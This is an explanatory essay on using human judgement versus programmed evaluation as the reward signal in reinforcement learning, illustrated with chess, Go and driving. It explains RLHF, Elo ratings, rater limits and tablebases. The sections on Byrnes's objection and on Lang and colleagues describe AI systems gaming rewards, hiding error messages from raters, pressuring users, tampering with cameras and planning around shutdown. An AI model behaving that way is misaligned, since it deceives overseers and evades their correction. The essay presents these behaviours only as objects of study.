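# Human judgement as a reward signal where machines outperform people: chess, Go and driving

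## Human judgement and programmed evaluation as sources of reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, called the reward signal, that measures how well things went. The system chooses its actions by a rule called a policy, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over the long run. Nobody has to show the system the correct action, whereas in the more familiar kind of machine learning a person labels every example with the right answer.

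A reward can come from human raters, who watch the system and judge what it did, or from a program that computes a score by a fixed procedure, such as reading off the result of a game or counting collisions. The second method is called programmed evaluation (often "programmatic" in the literature). One argument is that human judgement is the poorer signal whenever a task demands more search, speed or perception than people have. Board games are the obvious evidence for this. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) presented AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started from random play with no knowledge beyond the rules and within 24 hours played chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) at a superhuman level. It learned by self-play, meaning games against copies of itself, and no person graded its moves. Driving is a less clear case because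 a journey does not end in a win or a loss.

### What people can supply

The simplest thing a person can supply is a demonstration, a record of a person doing the task, which a system can imitate. People can also give scores ("seven out of ten") or comparisons ("the left one is better").

Comparisons became the standard choice after *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used them to train systems to play Atari games and control simulated robots. The method runs three processes at once. The policy acts in its environment. Contractors watch pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour and pick the better clip, call a tie, or declare the two incomparable. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict the contractors' choices, and the policy trains on the reward model's predictions instead of directly on those choices.

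The reward model is needed because a system may require thousands of hours of experience, which is more than people can judge. With the reward model scoring the rest, the contractors judged less than 1% of the system's interactions. They took three to five seconds to compare each pair, or between 30 minutes and 5 hours per experiment. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which Christiano and colleagues could not see how to write a reward by hand. They preferred comparisons to scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains, and comparisons were just as useful for learning.

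### Turning choices into numbers

A comparison is not yet a reward, so the method needs a rule that connects the two. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for inferring scores from pairwise choices. Let R1 be the reward that the model assigns to clip 1, summed over the clip's length, and R2 the same for clip 2. Then:

P(rater prefers clip 1) = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2))

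Suppose R1 is 1.5 and R2 is 0.5. The exponentials are about 4.48 and 1.65, so the predicted chance that the rater picks clip 1 is 4.48 / 6.13, or 0.73. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the rater picked clip 1 and 1.31 if the rater picked clip 2. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the sum of these penalties over all comparisons. Only the difference between R1 and R2 matters, so adding five to every clip's reward would not change the predictions.

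Chess has used this formula for decades in the Elo rating system. Dividing the formula's top and bottom by exp(R1) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(R1 − R2))). In the Elo system, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), with a draw counting as half a point. This is the same curve in different units, and one unit of reward difference equals about 174 Elo points. A 400-point gap gives an expected score of 1 / 1.1, or about 0.91. The international chess federation, FIDE, uses a printed table, which the formula closely approximates according to FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*. The current table, in the rating regulations of FIDE (2023), gives 0.92 for gaps of 392 to 411 points and 0.73 for a gap of 174 points, the same figure as for the two clips.

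Reward modelling resembles chess rating, but human raters settle its comparisons, whereas the rules of chess settle who won each game. The learned reward therefore tracks raters' choices rather than real results. If most raters like a showy sacrifice that in fact loses, the reward model can fit their choices closely and still give the losing move a high reward.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. This assumption lowers the 0.73 above to 0.71 and keeps any prediction from rising above 0.95. It suits random errors, which fall either way and cancel when many judgements are pooled, but it doesn't correct systematic errors, where raters lean the same way and pooling makes the wrong answer seem more certain.

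### What programs can supply

Programmed evaluations differ a good deal in how far anyone should trust them.

| Evaluation | What it provides | Exact or estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Result under the rules | Win, draw or loss in a finished game | Exact for the game as a whole; weak evidence about any single move |
| Tablebase value | The result under best play from a chess position with few pieces | Exact |
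| Engine evaluation | A forecast of the result from any position | Estimate |
| Logged collision | Whether the car hit something | Close to exact as a record; an estimate when it stands for safe driving |

An engine is a program that plays chess or Go and estimates how good a position is. Its estimate during a game predicts the reward, which is the game's result and arrives once, at the end. The estimate can be wrong, even when the engine is far stronger than any person. A tablebase avoids such errors because its makers have worked out every position in it backwards from the end of the game, but it covers only positions with few pieces on the board.

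The result of a game is a noisy teaching signal, because a player can blunder on move 20 and still win if the opponent blunders on move 30. These accidents average out when a program plays millions of games against itself. Collisions can't be averaged in the same way, because a car cannot have millions of them. Most bad driving doesn't end in a collision, so the number of collisions in a short test depends mostly on luck.

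Human and programmed evaluation also overlap. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of how developers train language models to reason, sorts rewards by how much human judgement goes into each one. At one end, a person supplies an answer, a preference or an acceptance criterion for every task, though a program can do the checking once the answer exists. Next come reusable evaluators that apply human criteria to many outputs, such as a reward model trained on comparisons. After these come signals from the model itself, from stored references, or from observable outcomes in an environment. A chess result and a collision are both observable outcomes, but a driving score that adds penalties for harsh braking and late arrival reflects human criteria throughout.

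### The argument, premise by premise

Stated in full, the case for programmed evaluation goes roughly like this:

1. In chess, Go and driving, how good an action is depends on a great many possible continuations, on events that take fractions of a second, or on details all over a wide scene.
2. People can examine few continuations, react slowly and sense little of a scene at once.
3. A program for the task does not have those limits.
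4. So the program's evaluations are more accurate than people's.
5. So they make the better reward signal.

Greater computing capacity does not guarantee accurate evaluation. A chess program that examines a million positions a second but scores them all by counting pieces will still misjudge any position in which the side with fewer pieces is winning. Capacity helps when the program is measuring the right thing. In chess and Go, the rules define winning, so anyone can check whether an engine measures the right thing by comparing its forecasts with the results of games. Kaufmann and colleagues likewise note, in their discussion of human feedback, that a reward a program can compute is easy to specify for Go, Atari or the computer game StarCraft, but much harder for self-driving cars or household robots.

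*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising solutions, contains evidence for and against programmed evaluation. When the reward is a measured return, a strategy can score well even if no human has used it. In 2017 the poker program Libratus beat champions with oversized bets that were not then part of top-level play, and a rater who judged by the expert habits of the day might well have marked those bets down. But a program with no human limit on its search is also better at finding loopholes, and most of the paper is about behaviour that satisfies a reward as written but defeats its purpose.

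### How limited are people, and at what?

Measurements support the claim about human limits. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) reviewed nearly a century of them and concluded that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the answer to one well-chosen yes-or-no question. A fast typist produces two words a second at five characters a word, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which makes 10 bits per second. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor inspects a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One record holder took in a scramble, worth about 65 bits, in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. The figures in the review range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, so 10 is an order-of-magnitude estimate. The senses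 gather around a billion bits per second, almost none of which affects behaviour.

Several of their observations fit the argument closely. Even grandmasters consider candidate moves one at a time. Vision is sharp only within a few degrees of the centre of gaze, and the feeling of seeing a whole scene in detail is an illusion. But they also remark that engineers designed roads and intersections for creatures that process 10 bits per second, and that the world usually demands less than that. If so, ordinary driving is designed to stay within the human limit, and the premise that people are slow applies mainly to emergencies.

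It is also debatable how much of driving the figure covers. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that it leaves out the unconscious signals the body uses to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would make the total vastly higher. He accepted the figure for conscious tasks. A practised driver's steering may well be more like walking than typing, but a rater who judges that steering is surely doing a conscious task.

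*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate of 10 bits per second measures how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person can remove per second. It is a speed of output, and raters use little of it. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit, and the contractors in the 2017 experiments took three to five seconds to make it, so they expressed a third of a bit per second or less. Any difficulty lies in getting that one bit right. At 10 bits per second, a viewer takes in about 20 bits from a two-second clip, and has to guess if those bits don't include the detail that decides the comparison.

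Having more options to choose from slows people's reactions, which can matter to a driver but hardly matters to a rater who can pause and replay a recording. According to Hick's law, which *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes, reaction time grows with the logarithm of the number of choices. At the 5 bits per second that Zheng and Meister list for such experiments, each doubling of the options adds about a fifth of a second.

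Extra time helps people less in chess. A middlegame position offers roughly 30 legal moves, so looking three moves ahead for each side means considering about 730 million lines, which would take a person 23 years at one line a second. In practice, strong players and strong engines both discard most lines without examining them, but the engines examine far more of the rest.

In experiments on "absolute judgement", people identify a stimulus drawn at random from a known set. *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception* reports an average capacity of around 2.5 bits over many studies, which is enough to tell apart five or six categories. Full use of a ten-point scale would require 3.3 bits. The stimuli were far simpler than a clip of driving, so the number does not transfer directly, but it gives some reason to ask raters for comparisons instead of scores.

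### Doing, judging and choosing the goal

"People are worse than machines at this task" can mean that people do the task worse, that they are worse at judging how well someone else did it, or that they are worse at deciding what counts as doing it well. The argument depends on people being worse at judging, but much of its intuitive support comes from evidence that they do the task worse, such as chess engines' long record of beating grandmasters.

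People can sometimes judge a task they cannot do. No person can perform a backflip with a simulated robot's joints, yet contractors could recognise a good one, and Christiano and colleagues listed handling such tasks among the purposes of their method. In chess, whether people can judge moves they could not have found depends on when in the game they judge. Anyone who has learned the rules can confirm a checkmate that they would never have found, but judging a quiet position on move 20 takes much the same look-ahead as playing it, so weak players also judge it poorly.

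Judging can also fail for reasons that have little to do with skill. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, separate several. One is partial observability, where the rater sees too little of the situation to judge it well. For example, raters watched flat images of a robotic hand meant to grasp an object, and the hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked the same on screen. A better camera angle might have fixed that. They class careless mistakes from haste or boredom as fixable too. They put difficult tasks in another class, because people can judge those badly even with full information and ample time. In one study they cite, evaluators with no time limit missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries. The argument about chess and Go concerns this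 last kind of failure, but it is much less clear which kind applies to driving.

More search or speed does not help with choosing the goal. In chess, the rules set the goal by making a win worth 1, a draw a half and a loss 0. A designer who gave only 0.2 for a draw would get a program that takes more risks, and no amount of computation could show that either figure was correct. Driving has no rules that set such scores, so someone has to decide how many minutes of delay a small cut in collision risk is worth, and whether frightening a cyclist counts against a car that never touched him. Once those weights are in the code, a program can apply them throughout every journey more consistently than any human rater could, even when the weights are wrong.

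## Does a rater's judgement limit what the learner can reach?

Training a learner on people's judgements makes it better at earning good judgements, and for a while that also makes it better at the task. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that eventually the learner can earn better judgements without getting better at the task, and that the raters' judgement then limits what it can do. David Silver worked on DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Their essay is a position paper without experiments of its own, so it supports this claim only by argument.

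### Judging an action before its consequences

Silver and Sutton object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert decides whether an action is good before anyone has seen its effects. For example, an expert might rate a health assistant's advice without waiting to see whether the patient gets better. The reward then measures what the expert expects to happen. They say this usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on the agent, because the agent cannot discover better strategies that the rater undervalues.

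A chess learner might find, by trial and error, a knight sacrifice that wins by force in 15 moves. A rater who can't see that far ahead would prefer a quiet developing move. The reward model, trained on such preferences, would then give similar sacrifices a low score, and the learner would play them less. If the reward were the result of the game instead, the sacrifice would bring a win and the learner would play it more.

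Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards, meaning signals that come from the environment after the agent has acted, such as exam results for a language tutor or measured strength for a system that designs materials. People can also supply grounded signals by reporting consequences, as when someone eats a cake and says whether it was tasty. An expert who marks only the recipe is prejudging the result.

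The argument therefore concerns when a move is judged more than who judges it. A person who watches a game to the end and writes down who won provides the same reward as a program that reads off the result. Even a strong engine that scores a move mid-game is judging it before the result is known. If a learner's only reward were a fixed engine's score for each move, it would inherit the engine's mistakes, just as it would inherit a grandmaster's, though the engine would make fewer. AlphaZero also estimates positions mid-game, but it keeps correcting its estimates using the results of its games. Programs still have a huge practical advantage, because they can play millions of games to the end, far more than any rater could watch.

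### Who chooses the measurements

Silver and Sutton accept that the learning systems of the 2010s mastered board games and video games but never moved from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many ill-defined rewards. Driving is open-ended in this sense, so people choose what to measure and how much weight to give each measurement.

Silver and Sutton suggest letting the user's reactions adjust that choice. A neural network would take the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and output a number that serves as the reward. If the user asks for help with fitness, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. The user would then say how satisfied they are, and this feedback would adjust the combination. They describe this as two-level optimisation, in which the upper level adjusts the reward to satisfy the user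 and the lower level trains the agent on the current reward. A small amount of human feedback could then support a large amount of learning without people. For a car, the network might weigh collisions, minutes of delay and hard braking, and passengers' ratings after each trip would adjust the weights, so passengers would not have to compare individual steering movements.

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on how to give reinforcement learning agents the motives their designers intend, thinks this plan would fail. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that a capable agent would find ways to raise each measurement that the user never intended. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent can fasten the tracker to a paint shaker. If it uses a Spanish exam, the agent can bribe or threaten the examiner. Adding the user's satisfaction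 to the reward gives the agent a reason to pressure the user into saying they are satisfied. For the upper level, Byrnes imagines a reward with 100 adjustable weights and argues that adjusting them is no use if every setting leads to dangerous behaviour. He concedes that the essay describes the scheme vaguely and that he may have misread it.

Silver and Sutton had partly anticipated this. They write that people could correct a bad reward by trial and error, as managers revise targets when they notice staff gaming them, and that there is no guarantee of perfect alignment. Silver said on DeepMind's podcast that he did not claim to have the answers. Byrnes agrees that correction works today. When a boat in a racing game piled up points by spinning in circles, its designers could switch it off and change the reward. He expects correction to stop working once an agent can plan around the possibility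 of being switched off. Sutton replied to him on X in April 2025, but Byrnes has kept to his view. In *Foom & Doom 2*, published that June, he stressed that programmers write such rewards in code, where they can't just state what they want in ordinary language.

How much this matters depends on what the agent can do. A chess program that can only move pieces cannot threaten anyone, and the rules leave little room for winning in a way its designers would regret. A car can steer and brake, so its likely failures are more mundane than Byrnes's worst cases, which concern much more general agents. For example, a car whose reward penalizes only collisions could get a perfect score by staying parked, but its designers would quickly notice.

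The objection also suggests that the ceiling may be useful. Byrnes points out that other researchers at DeepMind, working on a training method called MONA, discuss agents that use effective strategies people don't understand, and treat this as something to prevent. A rater who marks down everything that looks pointless will block both brilliant moves and harmful tricks. In chess this has no benefit, because an incomprehensible winning move hurts nobody. The loss is less clear in driving, where a strange manoeuvre that scores well in a simulator might be a discovery or might exploit a flaw in the simulator.

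### Ranking well and playing well

A learner can exceed the rater's own skill, despite what the word "ceiling" suggests. Some Atari agents trained on human comparisons beat people at games whose score the agents never saw. The learner is limited by how well the rater ranks behaviour, and a person can rank well without being skilled at the task, as the simulated backflip showed.

Suppose that a position offers three moves. Move A wins 70% of the time, move B 50% and move C 20%. The rater would never think of A and would play B. A learner with enough training ends up choosing whichever move the rater ranks highest, so there are three possible outcomes:

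| Rater's top-ranked move | Learner's chance of winning | Compared with the rater's own play |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | Better |
| B | 50% | The same |
| C | 20% | Worse |

If the rater recognises A as best when it appears on the board, the learner ends up playing better than the rater. If the rater still prefers B, the learner stops at 50%, and further training on the same judgements won't improve that. A rater who would play B might even prefer C, because people sometimes judge worse than they act, for instance when a move looks impressive on replay. A rater can make many mistakes, such as confusing B with C, without lowering the learner's ceiling, as long as they rank A first.

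In general, the learner loses the value of the best action minus the value of the rater's favourite. The rater's playing ability is not part of that calculation. Silver and Sutton's claim holds if the rater ranks a worse action above the best one, but not if judging is so much easier than playing that the rater ranks the best action first.

The ceiling can rise in two ways. First, raters can learn. Silver and Sutton themselves say that AlphaZero's discoveries changed how people play chess and Go, and players who adopted the new ideas presumably now rate them more highly. The word "impenetrable" fits a rater whose opinions stay fixed. Still, people changed their minds after a program trained on results had shown them what worked, which supports Silver and Sutton. Second, a reward model does not have to copy each of its raters' mistakes. It fits one pattern to many judgements, and that pattern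 may be right in places where the raters were wrong. The mathematics does not guarantee this, so it has to be tested by experiment.

### More raters

When individual judgements are unreliable, asking more people works very well against random error. Suppose 101 raters compare the same two moves, each is right with probability 0.6, and their mistakes are independent. The number of correct answers then averages 60.6, with a standard deviation of about 4.9. A correct majority needs 51, about two standard deviations below the average, so the majority is right about 98% of the time.

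If most people misjudge a class of positions, so that each rater is right only 40% of the time, the same arithmetic applies with right and wrong swapped. The majority is then right about 2% of the time.

| Number of raters | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

In his jury theorem, the eighteenth-century French philosopher Condorcet proved that as a group grows, its majority becomes almost certain to be right if each member does better than chance, and almost certain to be wrong if each does worse.

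An average over all positions can conceal the problem. If people are right 60% of the time on nine positions out of ten and 40% of the time on the tenth, a single rater is right 58% of the time and a panel of 101 is right about 88% of the time. A test on a random sample would show a large improvement, even though the panel is almost always wrong on one position in ten. The learner's own moves also affect which positions it meets. If raters overvalue a certain kind of attack, training will steer the learner towards positions with that attack, and the positions the panel misjudges may become much more than a tenth of those it meets.

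A reward model usually learns from individual choices rather than majority votes, but the result is similar. If raters pick the better move 40% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a reward lower than the worse move's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This is equivalent to rating a chess player about 70 Elo points below an opponent. More labels make the estimate more precise but do not shrink the gap, and a learner that maximises the reward picks the worse move however small the gap is.

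Allowing for careless raters makes matters slightly worse here, because a correction for random error treats the remaining answers as the rater's real preference. If 10% of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, half of those are right by luck, which accounts for 5 of the 40 percentage points. The other 35 must come from the 90% of answers that were considered, so the model estimates that an attentive rater picks the better move only about 39% of the time. The gap in reward, which already favours the worse move, grows from 0.41 to 0.45.

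Real raters fall between these cases because their mistakes are rarely independent. Chess players read the same books and learn the same rules of thumb, and people who watch the same video miss the same things. If a hundred raters share a blind spot, their judgements within it provide far less information than a hundred independent opinions would.

### What the rater cannot see

Systematic errors can arise even when raters reason perfectly well. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied partial observability, the problem behind the robotic hand's false grasps. They considered the case where the system sees everything but the raters see only part of it.

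In their model, each stretch of behaviour has a true return, G, the total reward it deserves. The rater sees only an observation, such as a video clip or a log file, and forms beliefs about what behaviour might have produced it. The rater then values the observation at its apparent return, G_obs, which is the average return over those possibilities, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. The probability that the rater prefers one observation to another follows the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model, with apparent returns in place of rewards.

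Standard training takes no account of any of this. Given unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns G_obs, up to a constant, and the learner maximises that. Let J be a policy's average true return and J_obs its average apparent return. Lang and colleagues then define two kinds of error and two kinds of bad behaviour:

- The overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and the underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs. Each is zero when the difference goes the other way.
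- A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to some reference policy, if its average overestimation error is higher and its J_obs is also higher. It looks better because the rater is more mistaken about it.
- A policy shows overjustification if its average underestimation error is lower and its J is also lower. It spends real value on making a good impression.

Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could describe the week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour on what to do next, but goes through the work in such detail that no time is left. The adviser is better informed, but the research suffers.

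Their main theorem is that a policy that looks best, by J_obs, but is not best by J must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy that is best by J but not by J_obs. The theorem requires that the same situation always produces the same observation, though different situations may look alike.

The result follows almost directly from the definitions. For any policy, J_obs minus J equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the other policy, so this difference is larger for it. It must therefore have a higher overestimation error, a lower underestimation error, or both. A higher overestimation error with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower underestimation error with a lower J is overjustification.

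A policy can be "deceptive" in this sense without any intention to deceive, because training favours whatever looks good. The theorem does not establish how often the policy that looks best differs from the one that is best. When they are the same, partial observability does no harm.

Lang and colleagues illustrated both failures with simulated agents that install software while a simulated rater reads the log. In one example, an agent can run the installation with a command that discards error messages. If the rater thinks this trick is unlikely, training favours it, because a log with no errors looks better than one with an error. In another, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log, and a suspicious rater assumes that the agent skipped the job. Training then favours a long, detailed log, even though the rater dislikes reading it. The agents changed their behaviour at almost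 exactly the levels of suspicion that the theory predicted. These problems are tiny and artificial, so the results confirm the mechanism but are little evidence of how common it is.

### A hazard outside the frame

Driving gives a simple example of the same mechanism. Suppose raters watch short clips from a car's forward camera. In 2% of clips, there is a cyclist outside the frame whom only the car's side sensors detect. Braking carries a penalty of 1, for delay and discomfort. Failing to brake for the cyclist carries a 10% chance of a collision, which has a penalty of 1,000. The clip ends before any impact.

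A careful car, which brakes only for these cyclists, has an average penalty of 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 per clip. A reckless car, which never brakes for them, has an average penalty of 0.02 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 2 per clip, 100 times as much. The raters see neither the cyclist nor the collision. To them, the careful car seems to brake for no reason in one clip out of 50, while the reckless car drives smoothly throughout, so they prefer the reckless car.

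If costs are counted as negative returns, the careful car has a J of −0.02 and, with a trusting rater, a J_obs of −0.02. The reckless car has a J of −2 and a J_obs of 0. Its average overestimation error is 2, compared with 0 for the careful car, so this is deceptive inflation. Training improves how the driving looks by 0.02 per clip but lowers the true return by 1.98.

More suspicious raters would not get this right either. Suppose they think a clip without braking has probability h of containing a hazard that the car ignored. An ignored hazard causes an average loss of 100, so they value such a clip at −100h, and they value a clip with braking at −1. If h is below 1%, they prefer clips without braking, and training produces the reckless car. If h is above 1%, they prefer clips with braking, and training produces a car that brakes in every clip. That car loses 1 per clip, 50 times as much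 as the careful car. This is a case of overjustification, because the car incurs a real loss to avoid suspicion.

No value of h makes the careful car score higher than the reckless one, because the raters can respond only to whether the car braked, and the right answer depends on something else. Lang and colleagues also give an example in which no model of the human leads to a good outcome under standard training. They describe an exception, which they call unrealistic. If the rater knows exactly what policy produced the clip and reasons perfectly about it, J_obs equals J and the problem disappears. Such a rater would treat a smooth clip from the careful car as safe and an identical clip from the reckless car as 2% likely to contain an ignored cyclist. But the rater would need to know how the car behaves before judging it, and to update that knowledge whenever training changed the policy.

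A program that scored the same video and deducted points for hard braking would also prefer the reckless car, so the problem isn't specific to human raters. A program does better here only if it has more information, such as data from the side sensors or a record of collisions. Even a collision record needs many clips to be useful. The reckless car hits someone in one clip out of 500, so a test of 100 clips has an 82% chance of recording no collision, and a test of 1,000 clips still has a 14% chance. Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward has a similar weakness. If passengers don't notice the cyclist either, they will complain about the braking, and their complaints will raise the penalty for it.

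The obvious remedy is to show raters more, with longer clips and views from every side. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few judgements based on full information, which are harder to get, with many easier ones based on partial views. This should help a lot with a car, which can't do much to its own cameras. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider a machine that can. It predicts what cameras and sensors will show and chooses actions whose predicted future looks good to people. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras, and the machine might use information about the tampering to make its predictions. The challenge is to get the machine to report that information, and Lang and colleagues described this in 2024 as an unsolved problem.

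### Correcting for the errors

If raters' errors are regular, perhaps a designer could learn the pattern and correct for it. On a known class of positions, a rater who is right 40% of the time is as useful as one who is right 60% of the time, because the designer can reverse all of the first rater's answers. Identifying those positions is hard.

Lang and colleagues tried a version of this, assuming that the designer knows the rater's beliefs exactly. They built those beliefs into the training in four variants of the software example, all of which standard training had got wrong. The corrected training found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed in the fourth because the rater's answers fit more than one set of values, a problem they call ambiguity.

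The hidden cyclist shows how ambiguity arises. A rater might value a clip without braking at −2 because they assign a 2% chance to an ignored hazard and value such clips at 0 when there is no hazard and −100 when there is one. A rater who valued every clip without braking at −2, hazard or not, would give the same answer to every comparison. The first set of values calls for the careful car and the second for a car that brakes in every clip, but no number of comparisons can show which set a rater holds.

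Lang and colleagues proved that once the rater's beliefs are known, the rater's values are uncertain only by a constant and by differences that average out under those beliefs. In some problems no such differences exist, so small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes about the rater's values. They admit that nobody has beliefs about every detail of a complicated scene, and suggest modelling what people expect about the few features that matter for the reward.

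In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 work on comparisons, asks whether anyone could work out a reasonable approximation to what a person wants, even with perfect data. He imagines unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. He thought the general problem was wide open.

His reason is that predicting people better doesn't help. A perfectly accurate model of a chess player reproduces the player's blunders too. To play better than the player while still pursuing the player's goals, a machine needs to know which moves were blunders, and accurate prediction doesn't identify them. Christiano therefore calls the model of errors "the main affair". The error models in use when he wrote were very simple, such as random choice with a bias towards better actions, and he doubted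 that a realistic model of human imperfection would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a formal version of this difficulty. They split a person into a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any goal. For example, someone who plays strong chess might want to win and be good at it, or might want to lose and be so bad at losing that every attempt produces a strong move. Both explanations predict the player's moves equally well.

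Nobody believes the second account, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't reject it on the usual grounds that simpler explanations deserve more credence. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The account of the would-be loser is almost exactly as long as the account of the would-be winner, because it adds only two minus signs, one on the goal and one on the planner.

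Some absurd accounts are probably even shorter than the sensible one. In one, the person wants nothing and simply behaves this way. In another, the person's only goal is to do exactly what they do. Each needs little more than a description of the behaviour, which every complete account must include. A believable account also needs a great deal of detail about biases, such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this detail makes the believable account longer, but they offer this as a conjecture, without proof.

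Choosing between clips is also behaviour, so the result applies to raters. Raters who prefer the reckless car may want safe driving but be unable to see the cyclist, or they may see the risk and not care. Asking them which is true is of limited help, because their answers are also behaviour that has to be interpreted.

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless, because people judge each other's motives and mistakes all the time and often agree. To do so, people must share assumptions that don't come from observation, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. A designer has to put some of these in by hand. In chess, the rules supply the main one, that the players are trying to win, so a losing move counts as a mistake whatever the player says about it.

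For driving, Christiano thought that simple models of error could be good enough to get a car from A to B, though not for designing a city or running a company. That seems right for inferring where a driver wants to go, but less clearly so for inferring how much risk the driver accepts. Someone who drives one second behind the car in front may be in a hurry or may misjudge the gap. Assuming that nobody wants to crash rules out the strangest explanations, but it leaves open how much time the driver would give up for a slightly smaller chance of crashing.

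With the goal fixed, a designer can at least measure raters' mistakes by comparing their choices with answers obtained without the raters. If such answers existed for every case, nobody would need raters. The measurements are useful when answers exist for some cases and people make the same kinds of mistake in the others.

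## Human chess decisions checked against exact answers

Tablebases now give exact answers for practically every chess position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. A researcher can look up whether a move from a real game gave up a win or a draw, without asking anyone's opinion.

### Working backwards from checkmate

To build a tablebase, a program lists every legal arrangement of a given set of pieces, once with White to move and once with Black, and labels a position as lost if the side to move is in checkmate. It then works backwards from the checkmates. A position is a win if the side to move has at least one move to a position that is lost for the opponent, and a loss if it has legal moves but all of them lead to positions that are won for the opponent. The program goes through the list repeatedly, using the labels it has already assigned, until it can add no more. The remaining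 positions are draws, because neither side can force checkmate.

Captures and promotions change the set of pieces, so the program first needs the tables for the new sets. Lichess' *Op1*, an article from a free chess site run by a charity, gives the example of a king, rook and three pawns against a king, rook and pawn. A correct table for that ending requires 175 other eight-piece tables to cover every possible promotion. If the program assumed that every pawn becomes a queen, it would need only 8, but it would get some positions wrong where the right move is to promote to a lesser piece. There are about 90 times as many legal positions with eight pieces as with seven, and Lichess does not expect a complete eight-piece tablebase soon. The partial one on its site covers 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions, including about half of the eight-piece endings that people reach in practice.

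An engine searches forward from the current position to a limited depth and scores the positions where it stops. Stockfish 8, the engine that *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) used as a benchmark for human play, scored them with a human-written formula with terms for pawn structure, mobility and king safety. Later versions use a neural network. In both cases the score is a guess about what happens after the search stops.

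Tablebases are exact only for the rules they include. They leave out castling, which hardly ever matters so late in a game, and some leave out the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

The choice of benchmark affects what counts as a mistake. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2022) counted a decision as correct if the player chose the engine's top move, and checked the results with a softer measure of how much worse the chosen move was. If a player has six winning moves, the strict measure counts five of them as mistakes, even though a tablebase would count all six as correct.

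### Twenty-five million endgame decisions

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used a six-piece tablebase to check moves from about 200 million amateur games on the Free Internet Chess Server and about a million international tournament games between the world's strongest players. They defined a blunder as a move that worsens the result under best play, turning a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. They excluded positions that were already lost, since no move can make those worse, which left 24.6 million amateur decisions and 880,000 by top players.

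For each position they counted the legal moves, n, and the blunders among them, b. The ratio b/n is the position's blunder potential, β, which is the chance that someone who picks a move at random will blunder. People do much better than that, and a simple model describes how much better. Suppose that a player is c times as likely to choose any given safe move as any given blunder. Then:

blunder rate = b / (c(n − b) + b) = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

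The best-fitting value of c was about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the top players. In a position with 20 legal moves, of which 18 are blunders, β is 0.9. For an amateur, each safe move has a weight of 15 and each blunder a weight of 1, so the blunder rate is 18 / (30 + 18), or 37.5%. For a top player, it is 18 / (200 + 18), or 8.3%.

| Blunder potential (β) | Random choice | Amateurs (c = 15) | Top players (c = 100) |
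|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 13.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% |

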